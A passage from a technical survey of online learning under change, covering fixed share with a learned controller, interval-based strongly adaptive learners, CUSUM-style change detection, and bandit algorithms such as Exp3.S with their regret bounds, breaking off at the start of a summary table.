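to the bound. Fixed share has q(t, j) = 1/N, which gives the usual ln N. With 1,024 experts, ln N is 6.9, but if the controller puts half of the shared weight on the right expert, the term is only 0.7. The penalty thus depends on how well the controller predicts the next leader on the actual data.

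A poor prediction can make the penalty larger than ln N. Hu therefore mixes a small fraction ε of uniform weight into q(t), which limits the penalty to ln(N/ε). The theorem does not guarantee that the controller will predict well. If the learning rate varies, the theorem bounds only a regret in which each round is weighted by its learning rate.

Hu's controller is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It takes a summary of each expert's recent losses, such as their average and trend, and compares the experts before setting α(t) and q(t). Hu trains it on completed sequences, using dynamic programming to find the best sequence of experts with at most S switches for each one. The controller learns to predict the next expert in that sequence and whether a switch is about to occur.

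The training objective for q(t) is an upper bound on the total switch penalty because it sums ln(1/q(t, j)) over all rounds, not just those with a switch. But most rounds have no switch, so a controller could score well by always predicting the current expert, yet fail at the switches, when the destination matters.

Hu tested the method on seven families of artificial data, with 32 experts, 600 rounds and 20 sequences per family. The baselines were exponential weights, fixed share, and a generalised share rule with hand-designed controls. The table shows the mean tracking regret for four of the families.

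| Family | Exponential weights | Fixed share | Hand-designed rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 25.70 | 19.58 | 19.38 | 18.93 |
| Drift | 23.71 | 19.59 | 19.09 | 18.64 |
| Mix | 23.09 | 19.55 | 19.52 | 19.39 |
| Adversarial | 31.31 | 21.39 | 21.19 | 20.64 |

The learned controller had the lowest mean regret in all seven families. It beat fixed share on every sequence in six of them and on 80 per cent of the sequences in the seventh, Mix. However, fixed share had already reduced the regret of exponential weights by 15 to 32 per cent, and the controller reduced it by only another 1 to 5 per cent.

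The advantage grew with the number of experts, in line with the theory. The controller lowered fixed share's regret from 60.95 to 59.54 with 64 experts and from 67.49 to 63.30 with 1,024. These figures measure regret against the sequence that generated the data, because finding the best sequence for so many experts took too much computation.

The gain was much larger on measurements of a household's electricity use, where the experts were simple forecasters such as moving averages and online linear regression. Against the best sequence of experts with at most 10 switches, the regret per round was 0.0193 for exponential weights, 0.0186 for fixed share, 0.0099 for the hand-designed rule and 0.0080 for the learned controller. The hand-designed rule therefore achieved most of the learned controller's improvement over fixed share.

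Hu also reports that the ranking was the same for 5, 10 and 20 switches and takes this as evidence that the result doesn't come from tuning to one setting. But the number of switches changes only the benchmark, and every method is measured against the same one. The controller's lead over fixed share is therefore 0.01054 per round in all three cases, which amount to one comparison from a single run.

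Hu kept each method's settings constant within a set of experiments, so fixed share did not use the best rate for each family. The baselines also did not include Learn-α or mixing past posteriors. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the gain a learner could get from a small grid of rates or from the average of its past weights, neither of which requires training.

### Experts that learn from the data

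An expert that updates itself during the run could learn from all the data or only from the segments in which it is the best. Fixed share takes each expert's prediction as given, so in practice the experts learn from everything. After a change, an expert may predict badly because it is still fitting the old data, and in that case moving weight to it quickly does not help.

Koolen and van Erven illustrate this with two experts that each track a rising mean, one designed for an increase of 0.1 per round and the other for 0.3. The data have ten segments of 100 rounds, and each segment rises at one of these two rates. In one data set, the mean goes back to 0 at the start of every segment. In another, each segment's mean starts where it would be if its process had been running unobserved since round 1. When the experts learned from all the data, the other segments distorted their predictions so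 much that the losses had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The two data sets need different treatment. In the first, a new copy of the expert should start from its initial state, as if the segment were the only data. Koolen and van Erven call this freezing. In the second, the copy should ignore the earlier data but still count the rounds that have passed, which they call sleeping.

No algorithm can do either with only one prediction per expert per round, because that prediction does not show what the expert would have predicted after learning from a different segment. The obvious solution is to start a fresh copy of every expert in every round and run fixed share on all the copies. The number of copies grows with t, so the total running time grows with T² instead of T.

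The copies are unnecessary if each expert is a hidden Markov model. Two copies in the same hidden state make the same predictions from then on, even if they started at different times, so the learner can add their weights. For freezing, the share step sends weight to an expert's initial states, and for sleeping, to the states the expert would probably have reached by now without seeing any data.

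Koolen and van Erven prove that both algorithms have the same regret bound as fixed share, but relative to experts that learn only from their own segments. The sleeping version is as fast as fixed share, and so is the freezing version if the number of hidden states is finite.

In Hu's electricity experiment, online linear regression learns as it goes, but the regret compares the learner only with experts that have seen all the data. A low regret therefore does not rule out that a regression restarted after a change would have predicted better. Climate models avoid this problem because they do not learn from the temperatures they predict.

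## Learners that restart on intervals or on detected changes

Fixed share keeps one set of weights and adjusts it slightly in every round. A learner can instead start a new copy of itself, which is unaffected by earlier data. It can start copies on a schedule and weight old and new ones by their performance, or restart only when a statistical test detects a change.

### Regret on every interval

Adaptive regret is the learner's largest regret against a single expert over any interval of a given length. Earlier work took the maximum over intervals of every length, a measure that *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) calls weakly adaptive regret. This measure is not very informative about short intervals. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* points out that no algorithm can get it below order √T over T rounds when losses are between 0 and 1. For T = 10,000 that is about 100, which is already the largest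 regret possible over 100 rounds.

Adamskiy and colleagues show that, for mix loss, adding up fixed share's exact worst-case regret on each segment of a comparison sequence gives the standard tracking bound. This means fixed share can follow a changing sequence of experts because it does well against any single expert on any interval.

Follow the Leading History, a method by Hazan and Seshadhri, starts a new copy of a base algorithm in every round and combines all the copies according to their past losses. After round t, the new copy receives 1/(t + 1) of the total weight. If the base algorithm is exponential weights, the learner can merge the copies expert by expert, just as it can merge specialists. The result is fixed share with a share rate of 1/(t + 1). With N experts, the learner then needs N weights in total instead of N for every copy.

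The schedule of share rates determines which intervals have the strongest guarantees. With ten experts, a rate of about 1/t limits the regret to about 11.5 on any interval that ends at round 10,000. Adamskiy and colleagues also consider a rate that falls roughly as 1/t², which limits the regret to 3.3 on an interval that starts in round 1, but to 20.3 on one that starts in round 5,001. They prove that giving up guarantees on early intervals altogether lowers the achievable regret on later ones by at most a constant.

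The optimality proof covers only mix loss. The upper bounds carry over to related losses such as squared error, but Adamskiy and colleagues leave the matching lower bounds for those losses as an open problem.

### Why one learning rate is not enough

For losses that are merely bounded, the best learning rate depends on the length of the interval. Jun and Ohn prove a bound for fixed share on any interval, but the user must set both η and α according to the interval's length to get the best rate. The table shows the interval bound derived earlier, with N = 10, α = 0.0001, and η tuned for either 100 or 10,000 rounds.

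| Learning rate η | Bound over 100 rounds | Bound over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 24 | 1,213 |
| 0.10 | 116 | 250 |

Each setting does well at the length it was tuned for and badly at the other. At η = 0.10, the bound for 100 rounds exceeds 100, so it guarantees nothing.

A learner is strongly adaptive if, on every interval of τ rounds, its regret is at most a power of log T times the best regret possible in a game of only τ rounds. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* introduced the term in 2015 and showed how to convert an ordinary algorithm into a strongly adaptive one.

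### A schedule of intervals

The method runs a separate copy of the base algorithm on each interval of a fixed schedule. For every power of two, the schedule divides the rounds into consecutive intervals of that length. In round 13, for example, the active copies are those for round 13 alone and for rounds 12–13, 12–15 and 8–15. Round t has ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 active copies, so round 10,000 has only 14.

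A copy on an interval of length m starts with weight 1/√m, or 1/2 if that is smaller. After each round, the learner multiplies this weight by

1 + (learner's loss − copy's loss)/√m,

again with 1/2 in place of 1/√m for the very shortest intervals. If a copy loses 0.5 less than the learner in some round, its weight rises by 12.5 per cent when m = 16 but by only 0.8 per cent when m = 4,096. Short-lived copies thus gain influence quickly, and long-lived ones are less sensitive to noise. The learner follows a copy picked at random in proportion to these weights.

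An interval that is not on the schedule can be split into scheduled intervals. For example, rounds 5 to 21 split into 5, 6–7, 8–15, 16–19 and 20–21. The lengths of the pieces at least double up to a maximum and then at least halve. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret on each piece is proportional to the square root of its length, so the longest pieces contribute most of the total, which remains of order √τ for an original interval of length τ.

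*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighting rule with one that has no learning rate. Each copy resembles a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on beating the learner. It bets a fraction of its wealth equal to its total past advantage over the learner, divided by one plus the number of rounds it has been active. After nine rounds with an advantage of 0.5 each, the fraction is 4.5/10, or 0.45. The copy's weight is proportional to the amount it bets, or zero if it has done worse than the learner overall. With this method, called CBCE, combining the copies adds regret of order √(τ log T) instead of order √τ · log T.

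A bound on tracking regret follows from the interval bounds. If the regret on an interval of length τ is at most c√(τ ln T), then the total over S + 1 segments is at most c√((S + 1)T ln T), because the sum of the square roots is largest when the segments have equal length. The learner does not have to know S. But as *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) observes, this bound includes the full regret of learning again in every segment, even if an earlier solution returns.

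These results describe how the regret grows, but their constants are large. With ten experts, exponential weights in each copy and an interval that ends at round 10,000, the explicit bound by Jun and colleagues is lower than one per round, a bound that holds for any learner, only if the interval is longer than about 5,900 rounds. The bound in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* never falls below one per round within that horizon.

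### More copies, and a link to discounting

Exponential weights can merge its copies, but most algorithms that fit a model cannot, so the number of copies matters. According to *Dual Adaptivity*, the full version of Follow the Leading History keeps t copies in round t. A pruned version keeps about log t copies, but its regret bound has an extra factor of log T.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists methods between these extremes. One of them, for losses that curve upwards at least as strongly as some parabola, lets the user choose the base K of the schedule. By round 10,000 it keeps at most 14 copies for K = 2 and 297 for K = 100. On an interval of 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is about two thirds lower for K = 100 than for K = 2.

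Yang and colleagues also prove that a strongly adaptive learner has low discounted regret at any rate of forgetting. Discounted regret multiplies the regret from k rounds ago by λ^k, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and three rounds, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, starting with the latest round. The same total comes from adding 0.5 times the regret of the last round, 0.25 times that of the last two rounds and 0.25 times that of all three. Discounted regret is always a weighted average like this of the regrets over intervals that end now, so a bound for every interval implies a bound for every λ, and the user doesn't have to choose λ in advance. For λ = 0.99, the weights sum to at most 100, and the bound is no larger than the one for an interval of 100 rounds.

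### A comparison with 1,000 experts

Jun and colleagues compared several of these methods in a simulation with 1,000 experts and 600 rounds. Every expert's loss was random, uniform between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 0.5 from expert 1's loss in the first third of the run, expert 2's in the second and expert 3's in the last, setting negative results to zero. The best expert therefore changed twice.

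In results averaged over 50 runs, CBCE adapted fastest after each change and had the lowest loss once it settled. Fixed share adapted most slowly, even though it was the only method that used the true horizon and number of switches. Once it settled, its loss was competitive with CBCE's, and it needed less computation than any other method.

The recovery-time formula suggests why fixed share was slow. For N = 1,000, T = 600 and S = 2, the tuning formulas give η = 0.67 and α = 0.0033. The favoured expert lost 0.125 per round on average and the others 0.5, so the limit on the recovery time is about 50 rounds, a quarter of each segment. Between changes, only about 1.5 per cent of the weight would be on experts other than the best one, which is consistent with the learner's low loss once it had settled. Doubling η would halve the limit on the recovery time, so at least part of the delay comes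 from a learning rate tuned for the worst case, not from sharing itself. The interval methods were also refined to start each new copy from the learner's current weights instead of uniform ones.

Later experiments do not show which approach is better. Hu did not compare the learned controller with interval learners. The four real streams in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* had no changes worth tracking. The paper also tried a set of eight experts, each active at a different time of day, so that the best choice would rotate. Every algorithm still did worse than the best fixed expert, because following the rotation took thousands of switches. Anyone with recorded losses can check whether there is anything to track before running an algorithm by calculating the gain from a few switches, as this paper did.

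### Detecting a change in the mean

An explicit detector keeps all its data until a test indicates a change, then discards them. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) analyse one such method, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a family of change detectors that dates from the 1950s.

Unlike in prediction with expert advice, the learner here observes noisy numbers whose mean is constant within each segment, and it estimates the current mean in each round. Its regret is the expected sum of the squared differences between its estimates and the true means. The observations must be independent, and the learner must know σ, a bound on the scale of the noise. It doesn't need to know T or S.

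ATC's estimate is the average of all observations since the last restart. To test for a change, it considers every way of splitting these n observations into the first a and the last b, and calculates

√(ab/(a + b)) · |average of the first a − average of the last b| / σ.

The statistic is the largest of these values. Dividing by σ and multiplying by the square root puts all splits on the same scale, so that a difference based on few observations counts for less. ATC raises an alarm when the statistic reaches

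√(6 ln n + 4 ln s + 2 ln(1/δ) + 3.4),

where s is the round of the last restart and δ limits the expected number of false alarms over the whole run. With δ = 0.05 and no restart so far, the threshold is 6.1 after 100 observations and 8.0 after 10,000. It has to grow because the number of comparisons grows, and noise would eventually cross any constant threshold. After an alarm, ATC restarts with only the latest observation.

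### Which changes the test ignores

Suppose the mean moves by Δ after a rounds. Once b more rounds have passed, the average is still off by Δ · a/(a + b). The squares of these errors add up to at most

Δ² · ab/(a + b),

plus at most Δ² for the first round after the change, when no learner could have known. Without noise, this expression is σ² times the square of the statistic. The test thus measures the loss that the change has caused so far, and the alarm comes when that loss reaches σ² times the squared threshold.

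If we ignore the noise, with σ = 1 and a = 100, a change of 2 raises the alarm after 11 rounds and a change of 1 after 67. A change of 0.5 never raises it. Since ab/(a + b) is always less than a, its product with the squared change stays below 100 × 0.25 = 25, while the squared threshold is above 37. The total loss from missing this change cannot exceed about 25, however long the new segment lasts. Gafni and colleagues therefore argue that a learner should not try to detect every change.

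### How a missed change hides the next

A missed change can still do harm later because the data from before it remain in the average. For example, three segments of 100 rounds might have means of 0, 0.8 and −0.4, again with σ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

1. At the end of the second segment, the squared statistic is 50 × 0.64 = 32, against a squared threshold of 41. ATC misses the first change, and its average is now 0.4, a blend of the two means.
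2. The mean then falls by 1.2, but only by 0.8 relative to the blend. At the end of the third segment, the squared statistic is 42.7 and the squared threshold 43.6, so ATC misses this change too.
3. If ATC had restarted exactly at the first change, it would have detected the second one after 69 rounds.

If the second change had instead raised the mean by 1.2, to 2.0, the blend would have made the change easier to detect.

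Gafni and colleagues call this effect endogenous confounding, because the learner's own missed changes corrupt its reference. They prove that ATC's threshold limits the effect. With high probability, and again ignoring the noise, the old data lower the squared statistic for the next change by at most a constant times the logarithm of the time since the last restart, plus a term for the false-alarm budget. Stronger contamination would require missing a larger change, which ATC would have detected.

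Other detectors avoid the problem by assuming that changes are far apart. *Adaptive Iterative Hard Thresholding for Online High-dimensional Quantile Regression* (2026) compares two adjacent windows of fixed length h and starts testing 2h rounds after the last restart. Its theorem then guarantees a restart within h observations of each change. ATC does not require a window length or a minimum spacing.

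### The bounds for estimating a mean

If the means differ by at most M, ATC's regret is at most of order

σ²(S + 1) ln T + M²S,

and no learner can guarantee a regret below order

σ²(S + 1) ln(T/(S + 1)).

The logarithm comes from both estimating the new mean and detecting the change. Even a learner given the change points would have to estimate each new mean. Its expected squared error after n observations is σ²/n, and these errors sum to about σ² times the logarithm of the segment's length. A learner that must also detect the change, and rarely raises false alarms, takes about (σ²/Δ²) ln T rounds to do so, with a loss of about Δ² in each. Δ cancels, as it does in fixed share's recovery, so detection adds a loss of about σ² ln T.

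The upper and lower bounds are close when changes are rare. For T = 10,000 and S = 10, the logarithm is 9.2 in the upper bound and 6.8 in the lower bound. For S = 1,000, the values are 9.2 and 2.3. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that a learner that knows T and S can reach the lower bound, and they leave open whether a learner that doesn't know them can.

These bounds are logarithmic because the loss is squared error, so comparing them with fixed share's √T bound for general losses does not show that detection is better. For absolute error, Gafni and colleagues state a lower bound of order √(ST). Fixed share also has a logarithmic tracking bound for log loss and squared error. That bound holds for every sequence of losses, whereas ATC's requires independent observations around a piecewise constant mean.

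### Experiments with the detector

In simulations with five changes and horizons from 600 to 9,000 rounds, ATC's regret grew in proportion to ln T, as the theory predicts. One segment was kept to ten rounds to make ATC miss changes. Testing only a coarse grid of splits raised the regret by a roughly constant amount.

ATC also had lower regret than both an average over the last 30 observations and an average with a discount factor of 0.98. Neither baseline is suited to long periods without change. For example, the 30-observation average has an expected squared error of σ²/30 in every round, which adds up to 300σ² over 9,000 rounds without a change.

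Another simulation compared ATC's growing threshold with constant ones. The mean rose by 0.75 at round 50 and then stayed constant for up to 30,000 rounds. A constant threshold of 4.81 gave the lowest regret at short and moderate horizons, but its false alarms accumulated until its regret exceeded ATC's. By the calculation above, ATC would usually miss this change, since 49 × 0.75² is only 27.6. Its regret was still lower at long horizons because a small permanent error added less regret than repeated restarts.

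The test on real data used the processor load of Amazon servers. ATC again did better than the two baselines, which adapted slowly after a large jump near the end. However, the test used a single series, and the researchers chose its four change points by hand and took the average of each segment as the true mean. Such a target favours a method that restarts. ATC tracked the load well with the noise level σ set to 1 or 4, but with 0.5 it raised so many false alarms that its regret kept growing.

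A restart could also keep more data than ATC does, since the new segment may already be many rounds old when an alarm sounds. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to calculate a confidence set for the round of the change after an alarm from any detector. The method tests each possible round and keeps those that the data do not contradict. Observations after the last round in the set belong to the new segment with the stated confidence, so a learner could retrain on them. The guarantee requires that the alarm is genuine and that the order of the observations before the change carries no information. An earlier missed change would violate the second condition.

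### Using fixed share to raise the alarm

Fixed share doesn't need a detector, but it can be used to build one. Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, run exponential weights and fixed share on the same data and subtract fixed share's total loss from that of exponential weights. The two perform about equally well before a change. Afterward, exponential weights keeps its weight on the old expert while fixed share shifts weight to a better one, so the difference grows, and the detector reports a change when it passes a threshold.

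In the running example with α = 0.001, sharing adds about 0.002 to the loss in each round without a change, so the difference has drifted down to about −10 by round 5,000. After the change, fixed share takes 29 rounds to give B more weight than A, and the difference then rises by almost 0.5 per round. It reaches a threshold of 5 about 60 rounds after the change. A smaller share rate reduces the downward drift, and Markovich and Puchkin set α = 1/T for their theorem on the period after a change.

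They use infinitely many experts, one for each parameter setting of a family of probability distributions. The loss measures how well a distribution's slope fits the data, which avoids a difficult integral and makes the loss quadratic. They prove that, with high probability, the difference stays below order log³ of the change time until the change. Afterwards it grows with the accumulated error of exponential weights, minus logarithmic terms. With a constant learning rate, the computation in round t is proportional to t.

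Experiments with the method used accelerometer readings from a smartphone, taken about once per second. The data included nine changes of activity for tuning and seven for testing.

| Method | Average delay, in readings (± standard deviation) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights against fixed share | 15.4 ± 10.4 | 1 |
| Exponential weights against Follow the Leading History | 16.3 ± 20.2 | 1 |
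| FALCON (learns to tell old data from new) | 18.4 ± 7.9 | 1 |
| KLIEP (estimates a ratio of densities) | 20.7 ± 12.3 | 1 |
| Kernel M-statistic | 25.9 ± 13.7 | 2 |

The difference between the first two methods is less than one reading, far too small to rank them on so few changes.

### Sharing, intervals and detection compared

The table compares the basic form of each approach. The work figures are for round 10,000, with ten experts for fixed share and the interval learner, and a single series of observations for ATC.

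| | Fixed share | Interval learner (CBCE) | Detector (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know | T and S, to tune α and η | Range of the losses | Noise level σ |
| Work in the round | 10 weights | 140 weights in 14 copies | Up to 9,999 splits, or 29 on a coarse grid |
| Small or brief change | Weights may not move far enough to follow it | A short-lived copy can follow it | Often no alarm, and the average blends old and new data |
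| Misleading run of noise | Weight moves and then returns | Weight moves and then returns | A false alarm deletes the record |

The last row shows the main practical difference. A false alarm halfway through 10,000 quiet rounds forces ATC to estimate the mean again from a single observation, which adds about 8.4σ² to its regret over the remaining rounds. Fixed share and interval learners never make such an abrupt decision, but they have the drawback of keeping some weight on alternatives in every round.

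The choice between a grid of share rates and an interval learner depends mainly on the experts and the loss. A grid of 14 share rates also stores 140 weights and removes the need to know S, so an interval learner adds little for log loss. It is more useful when losses are only bounded, because its copies react at different speeds, or when the base algorithm fits a model that should forget old data after a change.

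All three approaches rely on receiving every expert's loss, or a new observation, in each round. A learner that receives only the loss of the option it chose must also explore, or it may never detect that another option has improved.

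## Tracking changes when only the chosen option's loss is seen

Under bandit feedback, the learner picks one option per round and sees only that option's loss. For example, a website that shows one advertisement gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked another. The next section discusses a similar case, a predictor that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to learn when to abstain.

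*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that changes are hard to detect when the learner sees only the chosen option's loss. A good learner rarely plays poor options in a stable period, so it is slow to detect when one of them improves.

### The price of noticing a change

This difficulty doesn't arise in the running example, because A's loss rises at the change and a learner playing A sees the rise at once. It would arise if A lost 0.5 in every round and the other nine options lost 1 until B's loss fell to 0, because a learner that always played A would never see B's loss fall.

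The learner therefore has to explore. Let it pick an option uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds, and otherwise play the best option it knows of. It tries B with probability γ/N per round, so it discovers the change after about N/γ rounds. Each exploratory round adds about 0.5 to the loss, and so does each round of delay. With S changes of this kind, the regret is about

½ · (γT + SN/γ).

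This is smallest at γ = √(SN/T), where it equals √(SNT). For N = 10, T = 10,000 and S = 1, the learner should explore in 3.2 per cent of rounds. It then loses 158 through exploration and 158 through delay, a total of 316. Exploring in 1 per cent or 10 per cent of rounds would raise the total to 550. When all losses were visible, fixed share's tracking regret was about 26 for a change of the same size.

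If losses are noisy, telling apart two options whose average losses differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, so the delay grows to about N/(γΔ²) rounds, each adding Δ to the regret. Exploration adds γΔT. The best exploration rate γ is now √(SN/T)/Δ, and the total regret is about 2√(SNT), regardless of Δ.

### Exp3.S

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted weight sharing to bandit feedback with an algorithm called Exp3.S. It works with rewards, which here are 1 minus the loss. Write W(t) for the sum of the weights. In each round, the learner

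1. picks option i with probability p(t, i) = (1 − γ) · w(t, i)/W(t) + γ/N;
2. estimates the reward of the chosen option as its observed reward divided by p(t, i), and every other option's reward as zero;
3. sets w(t+1, i) = w(t, i) · exp(γ · estimated reward / N) + (eα/N) · W(t), where e is about 2.718.

The division in step 2 makes the estimates correct on average. For example, an option with reward 0.8 that the learner picks 2 per cent of the time gets an estimate of 40 when it is picked and zero otherwise, so its average estimate is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. The last term in step 3 is the share step, which keeps every weight above a floor. Without the γ/N in step 1, an option with a small but positive weight would still go untried for a long time.

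The estimates can be as large as N/γ, so the learning rate must be small, which slows recovery. Exp3.S uses a rate of γ/N. For N = 10, T = 10,000 and S = 1, the recommended settings are α = 1/T and γ = 0.122. With a gap of 0.5, the recovery-time formula gives about 1,700 rounds, compared with 210 for fixed share tuned for the worst case with all losses visible. The 1,700 figure describes only the average course, because the estimates are very noisy.

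If the learner knows S, Auer and colleagues prove that its expected tracking regret is at most

2√(e − 1) · √(NT · ((S + 1) ln(NT) + e)).

This matches the heuristic calculation up to a logarithmic factor. If S is unknown, setting γ = √(N ln(NT)/T) gives regret of order (S + 1) · √(NT ln(NT)). This bound grows linearly with the number of switches instead of with its square root. The table shows the bounds per round for N = 10 and T = 1,000,000, calculated from the general theorem.

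| Switches S | Fixed share, all losses seen | Exp3.S, S known | Exp3.S, S unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.33 | 1.31 |

The last figure exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. With 100 switches, a learner that knows S explores in about 10 per cent of rounds, while one that does not know S still explores in 1.3 per cent.

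### Choosing between exploration rates

With full feedback, the learner doesn't need to know S. It can run a copy of fixed share for each rate in a small grid and use each round's losses to evaluate every copy. Under bandit feedback, a copy with a different rate would often have picked another option, whose loss the learner didn't see, so the learner has to explore among the copies as well as the options.

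*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) describes bandit-over-bandit, an earlier method of this kind. It divides the horizon into equal blocks and runs a fresh copy of Exp3.S in each. A second bandit algorithm chooses the copy's learning rate at the start of the block and receives the copy's average loss at the end. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order N^(1/4) · T^(3/4) + √((S + 1)NT). For ten options and a million rounds, the first term is about 56,000. The second is about 3,200 with no switches and exceeds the first only when there are more than 300 switches.

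### No guarantee on every interval

Strongly adaptive learners with full feedback have low regret on every interval. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* proves that no bandit algorithm can do this. For any c > 0, no bandit algorithm has regret of order τ^(1−c), times a power of log T, on every interval of τ rounds, even when there are only two options and the losses are fixed in advance.

The proof shows that a learner with low overall regret must try the worse option so rarely that it can miss a short change. Suppose that over a million rounds option 1 always loses 0.5 and option 2 always loses 1, and that the learner's expected regret is at most 1,000. Each try of option 2 adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner tries it at most 2,000 times on average. If the rounds are split into 4,000 blocks of 250, at least one block has an expected number of tries of at most 0.5, so the learner has at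 least a 50% chance of never trying option 2 in that block. Now suppose option 2's loss drops to 0 in that block alone. The learner sees no difference until it tries option 2, so it still has at least a 50% chance of never trying it there, in which case it loses 125 more than option 2. Its expected regret on the block is therefore at least 62.5, a quarter of the block's length.

A learner that explored enough to do well in every such block would have much higher regret when option 2 never improves. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) uses the same conflict to prove a similar impossibility result for controlling a system with partial information. With an exploration rate of order 1/√T, the paper's own method has regret of order √T over the horizon, but no useful guarantee on intervals much shorter than √T.

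### Losses that react to the learner

Low regret on every interval is more than tracking requires, so one might still hope for a learner with regret of order √((S + 1)NT) for every S at once. Marinov and Zimmert rule this out if the losses can depend on the learner's earlier choices. Suppose there are more than three options, T is large enough, and an algorithm guarantees regret of order C√(NT) against sequences with at most one switch. Then for any S of at least order C², there is a problem in which its regret against sequences with up to S switches is at least of order

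(S/C) · √(NT),

or of order T if that is smaller. This holds even if someone tells the learner about each switch as it happens.

The algorithm would need C to be about √S to reach √(SNT) regret for a particular S, and it would then no longer achieve the best rate on problems with few switches. With C constant, its regret grows as S√(NT), which Exp3.S already achieves up to logarithmic factors when S is unknown.

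In the proof, one safe option is always fairly good, and in each phase a randomly chosen other option is slightly better. The adversary ends the phase as soon as the learner has tried the other options often enough to find the better one. A learner that keeps searching therefore incurs extra loss and never benefits from what it finds. If it stops searching, the phase continues and it misses the better option for the rest of the run.

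The problem remains even when the learner knows S. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, prove a lower bound for this case with two options and no noise. One option always has a loss of 0.5. The other has a loss of 1, except during spells when its loss is 0, and each spell ends as soon as the learner tries that option. The product of the learner's static regret and its regret against the best option in every round is at least of order ST. With 100 switches, a learner whose static regret is √T must therefore have a regret of the second kind of at least about 100√T instead of 10√T, ignoring constants.

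### When exploration pays for itself

The adversary in these proofs raises the good option's loss once the learner has found it. If the losses are fixed in advance, the option stays good for a while after the learner finds it, and the learner does better than the safe option until that period ends. Qian and Wei use this gain to offset the loss from exploring.

The paper's introductory example divides a million rounds into 1,000 epochs of 1,000 rounds, each with one spell of at most 500 rounds when the alternative to the safe option is good. In each epoch, the learner either plays only the safe option or tries the alternative in about 3 per cent of rounds and follows it when it is good. Exploring adds about 16 to the loss per epoch, and the learner finds the spell after about 32 rounds. If the spell lasts more than about 63 rounds, exploring gives a lower total loss than always playing the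 safe option. If it is shorter, ignoring it adds at most about 32 to the loss.

The learner doesn't know how long the spells will be, so it uses Blackwell approachability to adjust the probabilities of the two strategies from epoch to epoch and keep both kinds of regret within their targets. For N options, the general algorithm achieves both static regret of order √(NT) and regret of order √((S + 1)NT) against the best option in every round, up to logarithmic factors. It requires losses without noise and a known number of changes.

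*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, September 2026) removed both requirements. For any losses between 0 and 1 that are fixed in advance, its algorithm has expected regret of order √((S + 1)NT) · log⁴T for every S at once. The algorithm requires T as an input, but not S.

The algorithm's main learner is a version of Exp3.S that starts at a low learning rate η, suited to few switches. The algorithm reserves about half the rounds for tests by coin flip, and the main learner does not change during those rounds. The tests run on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, and each checks whether moving some probability towards a single option would lower the loss. Every test starts with nearly all its weight on following the main learner, so the many tests that find nothing add little to the regret.

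The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much the tests have reduced the loss. When this estimate reaches 4NTη, the algorithm restarts the main learner with twice the learning rate. The higher rate can add loss of order ηNT, but the tests have already reduced the loss by enough to offset it. The algorithm does not need to estimate S or locate a switch.

Because of the logarithms, this result only shows what is possible in principle. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound for ten options would fall below one per round only after more than five trillion rounds. According to Zhang, another 2026 algorithm adapts to an unknown S when the learner may choose any vector and the loss is linear in it, but it depends on the choices being unbounded.

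### Random losses within each segment

Algorithms could already adapt to an unknown number of changes when losses were drawn at random from distributions that stay constant between change points. Suk and Kpotufe credit Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner with the first such algorithm, from 2018 and 2019. Its regret against the best option in every round is of order √(LNT), up to logarithms, where L is the unknown number of distribution changes. Suk and Kpotufe's own algorithm ignores mild changes. Its rate is never worse than a rate based on how often the best option switches, and never worse than V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total amount by which the distributions move. The bound in terms of V matters for gradual drift, which can involve many tiny changes.

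Other methods add an explicit change detector to a standard bandit algorithm. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018) did this in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* and obtained regret of order √(MNT log T) for M segments. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) combines a detector with exploration that decreases over time, for options whose states keep evolving even when the learner doesn't choose them.

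A noise-free calculation shows why diminishing exploration helps when S is unknown. If the learner explores at rate √(N/n) when n rounds have passed since the last detected change, it makes about 2√(Nn) exploratory tries over those n rounds, and a newly improved option then waits about √(Nn) rounds for its first try. With S changes, there are at most S + 1 stretches between detections, and the sum of √n over them is at most √((S + 1)T). The total is therefore of order √((S + 1)NT), although the schedule doesn't use S. In the example with B's hidden improvement, a change at round 5,000 would give a regret of about 560, compared with 316 for the best constant rate.

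When losses are noisy, a short segment may end before the learner has tried the improved option often enough to be sure it has improved. *DAL* (2025), a framework that adds change detection to existing bandit algorithms, therefore assumes a minimum distance between change points that grows roughly as √T. Each shorter segment adds little regret, but the guarantee does not cover such segments.

### Why the results are compatible

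| Result | How the losses arise | Is S known? | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
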